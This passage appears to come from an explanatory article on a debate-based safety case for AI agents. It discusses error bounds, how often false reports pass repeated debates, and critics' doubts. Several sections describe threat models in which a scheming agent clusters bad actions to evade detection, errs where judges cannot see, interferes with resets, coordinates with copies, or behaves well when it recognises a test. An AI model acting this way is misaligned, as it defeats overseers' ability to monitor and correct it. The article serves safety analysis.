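The square root means that the average loss per decision shrinks as training goes on. If the agent also keeps making errors at a rate of ε′, the bound becomes

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The table uses ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, and ignores constant factors. The worst possible total loss then equals T.

| Decisions (T) | Loss while learning | Loss from lasting errors | Total, as a share of the worst case |
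|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 101% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2% |

The bound is uninformative for the first 10,000 decisions because it allows the agent to do as badly as possible on every one. If training updated the agent after every 10 decisions instead of every 100, the figure for a million decisions would fall from 11% to 2%. Beyond 100 million decisions, lasting errors make up most of the bound, so more frequent updates barely reduce it.

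The final report gets a stricter check. The developers use it only if it passes all n debates against a version of the model trained as a checker. Suppose n is 5 and a false report has a 20% chance of passing each debate. If the outcomes are independent, it passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts, while a true report with a 95% chance of passing each debate passes all five 77% of the time. But if the false report relies on a mistake that the judge always makes, it will pass however many debates there are.

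### From few errors to little harm

Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as though a competent saboteur had chosen it, because a scheming agent might err exactly where the judge can't detect it. The developer has to show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the next reset.

Suppose the agent takes 200 actions between resets, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more between resets is about 1 in 25,000. But an agent that concentrates its bad actions in a few periods can have the same average error rate and take 10 bad actions in up to 20% of the periods between resets. The developer therefore needs evidence that errors don't cluster, as well as a low average error rate.

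Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several periods, but the agent might interfere with the reset, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer actions to do the same damage.

### The sceptics' case

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. If a single action can be catastrophic, retraining afterwards is useless. They hope that earlier systems, used under careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe. They also suggest holding debates on many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, although this would solve only part of the problem.

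Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and introduced the idea of low-stakes alignment, is also doubtful. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview (Patel, 2026), he says people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If so, cutting off the agent's outside connection may not make its work low-stakes. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

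Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving held a public debate in August 2026, which gustaf (2026) published in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky, a researcher and long-standing critic of plans to build superintelligence, said at the start that he doubted people could solve the problem with anything like their present institutions. Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, the safety case sketch and the paper on prover-estimator debate, signalled strong disagreement.

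Much of the safety case depends on the developer's conduct, since the developer has to run the exploration checks, keep retraining the agent, reset the data centre and refuse to use a report that fails. Buhl and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly verify that the developer is following its own rules. A developer under commercial pressure could easily treat a flat reward curve as proof that training is complete, even if better tests were available.

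Buhl and colleagues would also combine the argument from debate with independent evidence, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave and studies of its internals. A weakness in one argument would then matter less, as long as the others don't share it. A model that can hide its best strategies throughout training may also be able to recognise a test and behave well, so evidence from its internals would probably add more than further tests of its behaviour.
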